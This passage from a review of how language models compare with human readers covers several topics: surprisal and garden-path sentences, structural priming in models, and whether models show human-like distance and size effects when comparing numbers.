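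GPT-2 also gets the order of difficulty wrong. People slow down most for sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", less for "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", and least for "The girl found the lamb remained calm". An earlier version of the study, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (2023), reports that surprisal also failed to predict which individual sentences would be hardest.

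Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, separated surprise about grammar from surprise about particular words. The slowdown they predicted for garden-path sentences was again in the right direction but smaller than the slowdown in human readers. Either reading difficulty depends on more than surprisal, or the models' expectations differ from people's.

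### Limiting the number of analyses

People might be more surprised than models because they consider fewer analyses at once. A reader who has decided that the girl did the feeding should find "remained" almost impossible, while a model that also considers the right analysis should not.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with networks that build explicit grammatical trees as they predict words. After each word, the software keeps only the k most probable trees and averages the next word's probability over them. The researchers trained 20 networks and tried twelve values of k, from 1 to 1,000.

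The predicted slowdown was largest when the software kept roughly 2 to 10 trees, but even then it was far too small. It was smallest with a single tree, because that tree was often so poor that "remained" was just as surprising in the clear version.

The researchers then started with 1,000 trees and used only those in which the girl does the feeding, which is the wrong analysis. The predicted slowdown was still far smaller than the human one. Choosing trees differently is unlikely to help, since these networks were already limited to the wrong analysis.

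The problem is that the networks gave "remained" too much probability after a wrong analysis. If the girl did the feeding, the word is ungrammatical, so its probability should be close to zero and its surprisal very high. The experiment therefore shows that a limit on the number of analyses can't be the full explanation, but people may still be much surer than these networks that an ungrammatical word won't appear.

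The results for ordinary sentences also count against the idea that people can keep only a small, fixed number of parse trees in mind. Surprisal predicted reading times for these sentences better when the software kept more trees. If people had a fixed limit, the same small number should have given the best predictions for both ordinary and garden-path sentences.

### Training a model on reading times

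Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any neural language model could have surprisals that correctly predict reading times. They trained GPT-2 further, or fine-tuned it, to make its surprisals predict the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected. Raising the number of milliseconds per bit could improve the predictions without improving the surprisals, so they penalised changes to that number. They tested the model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

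The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after "remained", where the effect is largest:

| Ambiguous sentence | Change that makes it clear | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | "who was" before "fed" | 7% | 73% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | a comma after "attacked" | 15% | 73% |
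| The girl found the lamb remained calm | "that" after "found" | 19% | 83% |

The fine-tuned model also got the order of the three constructions right. Fine-tuning also helped with constructions the model had not been tuned on. After fine-tuning only on sentences like the one with "fed", it predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for sentences like the one with "found", up from 9.6 before fine-tuning. It predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before, although it had become worse at predicting the text itself.

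The method did not work for every type of sentence. People spend longer on "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that the reader has to recall "the reporter" from further back. Fine-tuning on such sentences captured at most 22% of the difference and usually worsened predictions for ordinary text.

### What could refute the theory

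Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that under mild conditions, for any pattern of difficulty, there is a language model that fits it. So if researchers may train a model on the reading times it is supposed to explain, it is unclear what result would count against surprisal theory.

The proof gives each possible next word a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its difficulty. Suppose only three words are possible, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3:

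| Word | Difficulty | 2 to the power of minus difficulty | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

Each word's surprisal is 0.19 lower than its difficulty, and the theory adds a baseline equal to this difference. The difference varies with context, so the proof requires a baseline that can vary too.

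Surprisal theory therefore makes testable predictions only if something other than reading times determines which model to use. Cotterell compares fine-tuning to two episodes in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred another planet and found Neptune. When Mercury did the same, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which nobody found. Cotterell thinks recent work on surprisal looks more like the search for Vulcan.

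One remedy is to build independently measured limits on human memory into the models. Yoshida and colleagues suggest restricting the training, for instance to the amount of language a person might encounter. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) also criticise the reliance on neural models, which they say gives limited insight into deeper theoretical questions.

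### Do readers repair the sentence?

Timkey and colleagues conclude that a full explanation of the slowdown will probably need another mechanism, such as reanalysis. Yoshida and colleagues reply that the failure of existing models is weak evidence for another mechanism, since a neural model with suitable surprisals does exist. But they don't claim to have ruled out reanalysis. The reading times used for fine-tuning include any time people spent on reanalysis, so the model may have learned to represent that time as surprisal.

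The two explanations compete if surprisal theory claims that readers keep the competing analyses in mind, because readers would then have no need to build the right one afterwards. If the theory only describes how difficulty relates to probability, reanalysis could still cause that difficulty.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence because it separates the first look at a word from later rereading. Timkey et al. (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 readers and compared the results with 409 kinds of surprisal estimate. Surprisal predicted the early effects of words like "remained" well, but not the increase in rereading. People therefore seem to resemble the models in their first response and then take an extra step. GPT-2 has no counterpart to this step because it processes each token only once.

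The extra step may not be a repair, though. *Retracing the garden-path* (2024) found no evidence that readers go back strategically to the parts of the sentence they need to reanalyse. It suggests that they reread more often to confirm an interpretation than to revise it.

*Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) presents a model that separates the chance that a reader is misled from the slowdown caused by being misled and the slowdown caused by reanalysis. The model fitted human reading better than GPT-2 surprisal did. This supports separating the two slowdowns, but a good fit cannot show that the one labelled "reanalysis" comes from rebuilding the sentence.

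In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) measured how much each word changes the probabilities of the possible grammatical trees, ignoring how predictable the word itself is. For example, "table" may be more surprising than "cat" after "The dog chased the", but both words change those probabilities in much the same way. Unlike ordinary surprisal, this measure put the three garden-path constructions in the right order of difficulty. It still underestimated the slowdown and did no better than surprisal at predicting which sentences within a construction were hardest.

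### Why stronger models predict reading times less well

For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that this trend reverses. Surprisal from larger models fitted reading times less well, and the fit peaked after about two billion words of training. The larger models were especially good at predicting rare nouns and adjectives, which people anticipate less well because they have read far less text, so the models underestimated how long people spend on those words.

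In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) found that the reversal also appeared in models whose training data excluded the test passages, so it was not caused by models having seen those passages during training. According to Cotterell, the reversal refutes the assumption that the best model of the text is also the best model of the reader, which had made surprisal theory testable.

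Michaelov and Levy (March 2026) proposed in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability from the few words before it, and a bigram model uses only the previous word. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, reading times correlated more strongly with the frequencies of single words and word pairs than with those of longer sequences.

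They then followed three families of neural models through training. The more closely a model's surprisals matched those of a bigram model, the better they matched the time that people spent on a word before first leaving it. The two kinds of match had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. As training continued, the models learned more complex patterns and matched both the bigram model and the reading times less closely. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of match change together, but something else about early training could explain the better fit to reading times.

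Michaelov and Levy suggest that readers' eyes move on before their brains have finished processing a word. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word at first, while a brain response linked to its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they see it. More powerful models predict that brain response better, so their worse fit to reading times doesn't make them less human-like in every way.

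Simple statistics can't explain garden-path effects, however. A bigram model would give "remained" the same surprisal in both versions of the sentence, because the previous word is "lamb" in each. So the kind of model that best fits ordinary reading predicts no slowdown here. Michaelov and Levy limit their proposal to ordinary text and accept that more distant words also affect reading.

### Misunderstanding the sentence

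A slowdown doesn't show whether readers eventually understood the sentence. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested comprehension by asking people and 31 models one question about each sentence. The test used four types of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures: doubly nested clauses, sentences with easily confused nouns, and sentences with several negations.

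GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, got 46.8% right on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other structures. People did poorly on both, with 25.8% and 32.4%. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures mostly strain memory, where models have an advantage, while garden-path sentences require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

Much of GPT-5's low score had nothing to do with garden paths, though. It also did badly on some of the clear versions, where there was no wrong analysis to discard. These are its scores at low reasoning effort, with "no" as the answer counted as right in each example:

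| Garden-path sentence and question | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, clear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3% | 32% | 27% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 18.5% | 45% | 80% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7% | 45% | 53% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7% | 65% | 98% |

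GPT-5 averaged 64.5% on the clear versions, so the garden path itself lowered its score by about 18 percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came from sentences like the ones about the soldiers and the chef. The chef sentence is the best evidence here of a shared error, because it has the same ambiguity as the one about the girl and the lamb, and the question about it has a clear answer.

The question about the deer is much less useful because even in the clear version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", a reader may reasonably guess that he was hunting the deer. People got only 19.1% right on the clear versions, compared with 13.3% on the ambiguous ones. The policeman question is doubtful too, since someone who sees that the lights are off may well have seen the lights.

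The task was also harder for people than for models. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds, could not reread the sentence, and were marked wrong if they did not answer within five seconds. The gap between 25.8% and 46.8% is therefore weak evidence about whether people or models understand such sentences better.

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5's accuracy on the four garden-path types rose by 29 to 55 percentage points, to an average of about 88%, so its errors at low effort were not a fixed limit. In several smaller models, however, reasoning made garden-path comprehension worse.

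Across all seven structures, larger models tended to match people's order of difficulty more closely. The best match was o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But a model could match the order without doing worse on the difficult sentences than on their clear versions. That gap, which people show, was most common in models of middling strength, because weak models often failed both versions and very strong ones often passed both.

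### Nested clauses

Clauses inside other clauses are difficult even without a misleading opening. In "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", the reader has to remember three nouns and then match them to verbs in reverse order. The sentence means that the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed.

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 such sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Half described plausible events and half implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. They asked 9,720 questions about who did what and what followed from it.

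The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 without extended reasoning fell steadily from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. At first they did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences, but by six levels they were more accurate on the plausible ones by over 9 percentage points. The models seem to have relied more on what usually happens as the structure became harder to follow, which resembles belief bias.

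Some of the gap may come from strange wording, because the implausible sentences include phrases like "the bat that the elephant sprayed at". Extended reasoning sharply reduced the gap in Claude. On the easiest questions about six-level sentences, Claude got 80.9% right for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones without extended reasoning, and 94.6% and 91.9% with it.

People's accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% at one level to 67% at two and 39% at three, then rose to 72% at four. Plausibility helped them at two and four levels but hurt them at three. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may switch strategies when meaning and structure conflict.

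The human test was far too small to support this. In each condition, three of the 24 volunteers each answered six questions about a single sentence. The apparent recovery from 39% to 72% is a change from 7 correct answers out of 18 to 13 out of 18. Different people gave those answers about a different sentence, so an easier sentence or three better readers could explain the change.

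## Structural priming, or reuse of a recent sentence's grammar

People also tend to reuse the grammar of a sentence they have just read, which is called structural priming. For example, English has two ways to describe the same gift. "The girl gave the boy the ball" is the double-object form, and "The girl gave the ball to the boy" is the prepositional form. People who have just read the double-object version are more likely to say "The baker gave the lady the cake" than people who have just read the prepositional version. Psychologists call the first sentence the prime and the later one the target.

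Priming is a processing bias in which an earlier sentence shifts a later choice between two forms, even though there is no obvious reason it should. It is not strictly an error, because both forms are correct.

People show priming even when the prime and the target have no content words in common, as with "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken" and "The guest threw the lady the pot", which suggests that they are not simply repeating words. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which nonsense such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk" had a similar effect to an ordinary sentence. Psychologists therefore take priming as evidence that people represent a sentence's grammar separately from its words.

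### Two explanations of priming in people

One explanation for structural priming is residual activation, in which using a structure leaves it briefly active and so easier to reuse. Another is error-driven learning, in which people constantly predict what they will hear or read and adjust their expectations when they are wrong. Both processes could operate at once.

The accounts differ over unexpected primes. "Give" appears more often in the double-object form. Suppose that after "give" a person expects that form with a probability of 0.9 and the prepositional form with a probability of 0.1, and then closes a tenth of the gap between expectation and outcome:

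change = 0.1 × (1 − expected probability of the form that appeared)

A double-object prime raises the expectation of that form by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, while a prepositional prime raises the expectation of its form by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The less expected form therefore primes more strongly. People show this pattern too, which is called the inverse frequency effect. Simple residual activation doesn't predict it, because the activation a structure leaves doesn't depend on how surprising it was. Psychologists therefore treat the effect as a signature of error-driven learning.

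### Measuring priming in a model

To test a language model, researchers place a prime before a target and calculate the target's probability. They then repeat this with a prime that has the same content but the other form. Sinclair and colleagues define the priming effect as:

priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. In an invented example, "The baker gave the lady the cake" has a log probability of −38.0 after a double-object prime and −39.2 after a prepositional one. The priming effect is 1.2 nats, so the target is e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as probable after the matching prime. An effect of zero means the form of the prime makes no difference.

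### Evidence that models show priming

Some of the first experiments treated priming as a kind of learning. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) further trained each of 75 LSTMs, an older type of network, on 20 sentences with the same structure. They then measured how far surprisal fell on 50 new sentences with different nouns and verbs. It fell most when the new sentences had the same structure as the training sentences.

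The networks also grouped different kinds of relative clause together. "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee" both contain a relative clause, but no single word marks all such clauses. Training on one kind still lowered surprisal for other kinds more than for sentences that used the same content words but joined two verbs with "and". However, Prasad and colleagues found no evidence that networks that grouped the clauses best were better at subject-verb agreement, so it is unclear how much the networks used this similarity elsewhere.

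Sinclair and colleagues tested models for priming without training them further. They built about 1.3 million prime-target pairs, including a core set in which the two sentences shared no words, not even "the" or "to", and had no closely associated words. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, still showed priming. The effect was stronger when the sentences were related in meaning, when the prime was closer to the target, and when the model had read several primes with the same form.

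Priming also works across languages, where there are fewer words to repeat. In 2023, Michaelov and colleagues reported that in multilingual models, a sentence in one language can prime the matching structure in another. In 2025, Arnett and colleagues trained small bilingual models and found that priming was less robust between less similar languages. Similar languages tend to share vocabulary as well as grammar, so either could explain the difference.

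All these experiments measured the probability of sentences that researchers had written. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) instead had seven base models complete sentence openings such as "The student sent the". Every model produced each form more often after a matching prime than after no prime, a prime with neither form, or a prime with the other form.

In free completion, a model can repeat words as well as grammar. After "gave a toy to a man", a prepositional completion of "The student sent the" will probably repeat "to". The increase in double-object completions is better evidence of structural priming, since that form has no preposition to repeat. Pucci and colleagues also found that completions with the same structure as the prime repeated more of its words, and that priming was stronger when the new sentence began with a person from the prime.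 The experiment can't show whether reusing the structure led to repeating the words or the reverse.

### Differences from priming in people

In people, priming usually works for both of two alternative sentence forms. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found that it was often uneven between the forms in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In the core set, both forms showed positive priming for only 26% to 38% of items. Double-object targets generally showed more priming than prepositional ones, whereas people tend to show the reverse.

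Part of the negative correlation between the two scores comes from how they are measured. Both versions of a target sentence begin with the same words, such as "The baker gave the". If a double-object prime makes those words more probable, it raises the double-object score and lowers the other by the same amount, even though the two versions do not yet differ. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after the shared opening, the correlation in the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

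Repeated small words also affected priming more in the models than in people. Repeating a verb strengthens priming in both. Repeating a preposition makes little difference to people, but it was one of the strongest predictors of priming in the models. Repeated determiners, such as "the" and "a", had a large effect in the models too.

Models may also reuse grammar from a conversation more than people do. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed 707 written dialogues in which 16 models had replaced one speaker's later turns. Eberstadt counted how many grammatical patterns, such as a noun phrase made of a determiner and a noun, each reply reused from the previous turn. All eight instruction-tuned models reused more of these patterns than the people they replaced.

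Most of that difference came from the number of grammatical patterns in the replies, because a reply with more patterns has more chances to match one. When Eberstadt compared replies with equal numbers of patterns, three instruction-tuned models no longer differed detectably from people. The excess was clearest in the eight base models, whose odds of reusing a given pattern were about 2 to 2.5 times as high as people's. Even this excess may not be structural priming, since a reply usually continues the topic of the previous turn, and some topics favour particular phrases.

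### The inverse frequency effect as a test

Zhou, Frank and McCoy used the inverse frequency effect to study how models adapt to a prompt in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (2024). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. If prediction errors drive in-context learning, verbs should prime more strongly when they appear in their less usual grammatical structure.

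They measured each model's preference between the two forms for 22 verbs, then tested how strongly sentences with each verb primed other sentences:

| Models | Inverse frequency effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, three sizes | none |
| Llama 2, three versions | right direction, but reliable in all three only for double-object primes with a pronoun, as in "gave her a book" |
| GPT-3 | reliable for both forms with a pronoun, but not without one |

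Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes more like error-driven learning as models grow. The evidence is still patchy, because even the largest model showed the effect reliably in only half of the conditions. Jumelet and colleagues found better support with a different analysis of several models together. Primes in that analysis had stronger effects when they were surprising or used a verb's less preferred form. This may also explain some of the lopsidedness, since most verbs in those models favoured the prepositional form, which made double-object primes less expected.

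The effect is weaker evidence about how models work than about how people do. Jumelet and colleagues point out that error-driven learning in people leaves a pattern in what they write, and models train on that writing. A model could therefore learn that unusual structures are especially likely to recur, without computing any error when it reads the prime. This imitation reading could also explain why larger models show the effect more clearly, since they learn subtler patterns.

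*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) provides a more direct test by looking for the process inside Llama models. The researchers gave the models several sentences that used the same verb in the same form, recorded the model's state at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged such states into a steering vector. They then added this vector while the model processed a target sentence with no prime before it. From the middle layers onward, the vectors reproduced ordinary priming for all 22 verbs.

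The vectors also encoded each verb's preference between the two forms. When the researchers reversed that preference in the vectors, the preference's effect on the target reversed too. When they gave every verb the same preference, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. The models' choice of structure therefore depends causally on this information.

However, the vectors did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. Vectors from verbs that prefer the prepositional form made that form more likely in the target, and the effect was larger for verbs with a stronger preference. Error-driven learning predicts the opposite. The vectors did contain information about the mismatch between the verb's preference and the prime's form, and editing this information changed later choices as an error signal should. But without editing, the information did not have that effect. Zhou and colleagues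 compare the vectors to residual activation and suggest that error-driven adaptation needs some further process. They took the vectors only from the verb, so they could have missed an error signal that develops later in the sentence.

### Priming by an abandoned analysis

Garden-path sentences are another way to distinguish the two accounts. Someone who reads "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first takes the deer as the object of "hunted", then has to drop that reading at "ran".

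Van Gompel and colleagues reported in 2006 that a grammatical analysis people abandon while reading a sentence still primes them. Participants read a sentence in which the noun after "hunted" first seems to be its object but turns out not to be, then completed a fragment like "While the nurse washed". They gave the fragment's verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when the sentence they had read included a comma after "hunted".

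Residual activation predicts this result, since the object analysis should stay active after the reader gives it up. Error-driven learning predicts the opposite, because the failure of the object analysis is an error that should make the reader expect objects less. Human data show only the net effect of the two mechanisms.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tried to separate them in 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. The main measure was how strongly a model preferred to treat a later noun phrase as an object:

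object preference = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

The two strings contain the same words and differ only in where the comma falls. Ding compared this preference after four kinds of prime:

| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods |
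| Verb that cannot | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods |

Only the top left sentence is a garden path sentence. Ding calculated the difference between the "hunted" and "slept" versions without a comma, then subtracted the difference between the versions with a comma. This removes any effect of the verb alone or the comma alone, and leaves what Ding calls the residue of the abandoned analysis.

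The residue averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds of treating the later noun phrase as an object. It was positive in all 22 models in this experiment. Ding also tested primes in which the deer is the object, such as "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". The residue was 76% as large as the effect of these primes, so giving up the object reading removed only about a quarter of its influence.

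The same primes had a second effect, which Ding calls adaptation. After one garden-path sentence, the models gave a higher probability to another of the same kind, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". Ding measured this through the surprisal of "cried", which the residue should raise and adaptation should lower. The two effects nearly cancelled out on average. The residue was larger when the model had given a higher probability to an object after "hunted", while adaptation was larger when "ran" had been more surprising, as expected under error-driven learning.

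Activation patching located the residue and the adaptation in different parts of the prime. In nine models, Ding replaced the internal states for "the deer" with states from the version with a comma, where the deer is a subject from the start. On average, 37% of the residue remained, but in the two largest models only about 1% did. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left the residue intact on average but removed much of the adaptation.

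This fits how these models process text. A model computes its states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and cannot change them afterward. Later words can draw both on those states, which mark the deer as an object, and on the states for "ran into the woods", which reflect the correction. Residual activation and error-driven learning therefore each describe part of what happens in the models. People may produce the same net effect quite differently, since the human data don't show that their memory of "the deer" also stays unchanged.

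Simply repeating the human experiment on the models would have given a misleading result. Ding had 12 models complete fragments and made the same comparison as van Gompel and colleagues. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models produced significantly fewer objects after garden-path primes than after primes with a comma. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 17.6 percentage points.

This happened because the models also copied the missing comma and wrote new garden-path sentences in up to 29% of their completions. In these sentences the noun phrase after the verb is not its object, so they counted as evidence against a residue of the misreading. Once Ding excluded them, all 12 models produced more objects after garden-path primes. People had completed the fragments aloud, so they had no punctuation to copy.

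### Grammar or word-level cues

Word-level cues affect the size of priming in models, as the results for repeated prepositions show. Ding found another such cue by testing primes like "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contain the string "hunted the deer" even though the grammar rules out the deer as the object of "hunted". The string had little effect in most models, with a median of 12% of the residue, but the share was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two Qwen models. So even some strong models respond to a familiar sequence of words when a full grammatical analysis would rule out the reading it suggests.

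Word-level cues cannot easily explain all of the priming. The core set of Sinclair and colleagues had no shared words, and Ding's patching experiment changed only the states that the model had computed for "the deer", not the words themselves. Replacing those states with others from the same sentence in a different context, where the deer was also an object, preserved 70% to 111% of the residue. The information that later words receive from "the deer" is therefore mostly its grammatical role.

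Structural priming in language models is good evidence that they represent something more abstract than words, but this need not be a full grammatical tree. "Gave the boy the ball" and "threw the lady the pot" have the same sequence of word types: verb, determiner, noun, determiner, noun. A model could reuse that sequence without grouping the words into phrases. Pucci and colleagues found that about 70% of completions were longer than their primes, which suggests that the models were not just copying a fixed sequence. However, a longer sentence can still contain the same sequence. Prasad and colleagues' experiment with relative clauses provides stronger evidence, because the clauses differ in word order, but it used small networks of an older type.

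Priming is weaker evidence that people and models share a process. Human writing already contains priming, so training a model to predict it rewards raising the probability of any structure that has just appeared. The model must represent the structure in some form to do this, but it need not reuse it for the same reason people do. Jumelet and colleagues suggest testing models on training text whose statistics researchers control. If the inverse frequency effect appeared in a model whose training text lacked that pattern, the model could not have copied it from people.

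## Distance and size effects in comparing numbers

Adults find it easy to say which of two digits is larger, but they are slower and make more mistakes with some pairs than with others. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, describe three effects that psychologists have found many times in adults, children and other primates:

| Effect | People are faster when the numbers are | Faster pair | Slower pair |
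|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | further apart | 1 and 9 | 1 and 2 |
| Size | smaller, at the same distance | 1 and 2 | 8 and 9 |
| Ratio | in a larger ratio | 1 and 2 (ratio 2) | 8 and 9 (ratio 1.125) |

### The compressed number line

The usual explanation is that people place numbers on a mental number line and compare their positions, which is harder when the positions are close together. An evenly spaced line would explain the distance effect but not the size effect, since 1 and 2 would be as far apart as 8 and 9. Psychologists therefore think the line is compressed, so that a number's position depends on its logarithm:

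distance between x and y = |ln x − ln y| = ln(larger / smaller)

On a logarithmic number line, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart, 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart, and 1 and 9 are 2.20 apart, so all three effects follow. The distance between two numbers depends only on their ratio, so 10 and 20 should be as easy to compare as 1 and 2.

People also learn a symbolic system for exact calculation through their culture. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) contrasts it with the older, approximate sense of quantity behind the number line. Infants did not use this approximate sense when choosing crackers. Most experiments on adults use the digits 1 to 9, partly because people have to work out the tens and units of larger numbers.

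### Measuring difficulty without reaction times

The time a language model takes to respond depends on the length of the text, not on how hard the comparison is. Researchers therefore need a substitute for reaction time, and one option is the model's confidence in the right answer:

confidence = P(right answer) / (P("yes") + P("no"))

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, used this measure with GPT-3. When they asked the model to compare two numbers directly, it was almost certain of the answer. They made the task harder by assigning the numbers to x and y and asking whether x was less than y. GPT-3's confidence then rose with the distance between the numbers. When the model compared the sizes of animals, its confidence also rose with the difference in size.

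Other results did not fit a human-like number line. GPT-3 showed no distance effect for letters of the alphabet, and it was more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. It was also more confident with hundreds than with single digits, although a compressed line predicts no difference, because 200 is twice 100 just as 2 is twice 1. People compare two things faster when the larger one is also in larger print. Shaki and colleagues used capital letters to imitate larger print. They found the effect for animals, but for numbers it reversed when they asked which was "greater" instead of "larger".

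Shaki and colleagues doubt that GPT-3 copied its distance effect from text. They expect comparisons of neighbouring numbers to be more common online than comparisons of distant ones, which should make a model more confident about close pairs, not less. They did not count such comparisons.

Another option is to measure how similar a model's internal states are for two numbers. Shah and colleagues assumed that the more similar the states, the longer it would take to tell the numbers apart. They tested six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, on the numbers 1 to 9. Straight lines fitted to the average similarity at each distance explained 95% of the variation, and curves for the ratio effect explained 79%. The size effect was strong for digits, with 84% of the variation explained, but weaker for number words.

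Even the result for digits is poor evidence of a compressed line. Shah and colleagues measured the size effect by grouping pairs by their smaller number and averaging over all distances. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 8 and 9, which are 1 apart, so a model with evenly spaced numbers would seem to show a size effect too. When they arranged each model's numbers along a single line, the positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the numbers' logarithms. The numbers 2 and 9 were especially out of place.

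Hu and colleagues used the same approach on newer models and put the numbers in sentences about different tasks, such as counting apples or naming the next number. The distance and ratio effects appeared in nearly every task. The size effect was consistent in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained further on mathematical text, it appeared for sentences about larger numbers and the next number and not for those about smaller numbers and the previous number. If the model used a fixed number line, the size effect should not depend on the direction of the question, although the measure of size has the same flaw here.

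### Similar in size or similar in spelling

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested compression more directly. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from logarithmic distance, as on the human mental number line, and from edit distance, which is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other.

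For example, 2 and 4 differ by one character, and so do 102 and 104. But the logarithmic distance is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 for the first pair and ln 104 − ln 102 = 0.02 for the second. Marjieh and colleagues convert this distance, d, into 1 − e^(−d), which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. They then turn both measures into similarities between 0 and 1:

| Pair | Characters changed | Logarithmic distance | Similarity in spelling | Similarity in size |
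|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 102 and 104 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 199 and 205 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Similarity in size alone explained about 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, and adding similarity in spelling raised this to 73%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers lowered the combined figure to 57%, which suggests compression. Telling the models that the numbers were integers reduced the influence of spelling but did not remove it.

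This mixture may not be an error, since "similar" could reasonably refer to how two numbers look. The researchers therefore also tried a question with a clear answer. Models had to choose which of two test tubes had a chemical concentration closer to a target, for example 685 or 791 parts per million when the target was 785. Llama-3.1-8b wrongly chose the tube that shared more digits with the target, such as 685, 37% of the time. The error rate was 11% for Llama-3.1-70b and 0.02% for GPT-4o.

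From the similarity ratings, one would have expected the last two models to rank in the opposite order. Spelling alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in Llama-3.1-70b's. A model can evidently rate the similarity of numbers partly by their spelling and still compare their sizes correctly.

### Codes based on digits and waves

A model could also store each digit separately, without placing the whole number on a line. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found evidence of this in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the code they describe, each digit t has a position on a circle:

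position of t = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Each step is a turn of 36 degrees, so 9 is next to 0, as on the dial of a combination lock. On a number line they would be far apart.

Levy and Geva looked for this code with probes, simple formulas fitted to read a property from a model's internal state. Their probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in one model and 92% in the other. A probe that treated the whole number as one position on a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

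Llama 3 8B's errors also fit a digit-based code. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva then had it compare numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens did and 8% when the hundreds did. If the model represented numbers along a number line, it should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds differed, because those numbers are furthest apart.

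A digit-based code has an advantage for exact arithmetic. If a model stored 120 as a single size, a 1% error could turn it into 121. A 1% error in a digit's position on its circle would not change the digit.

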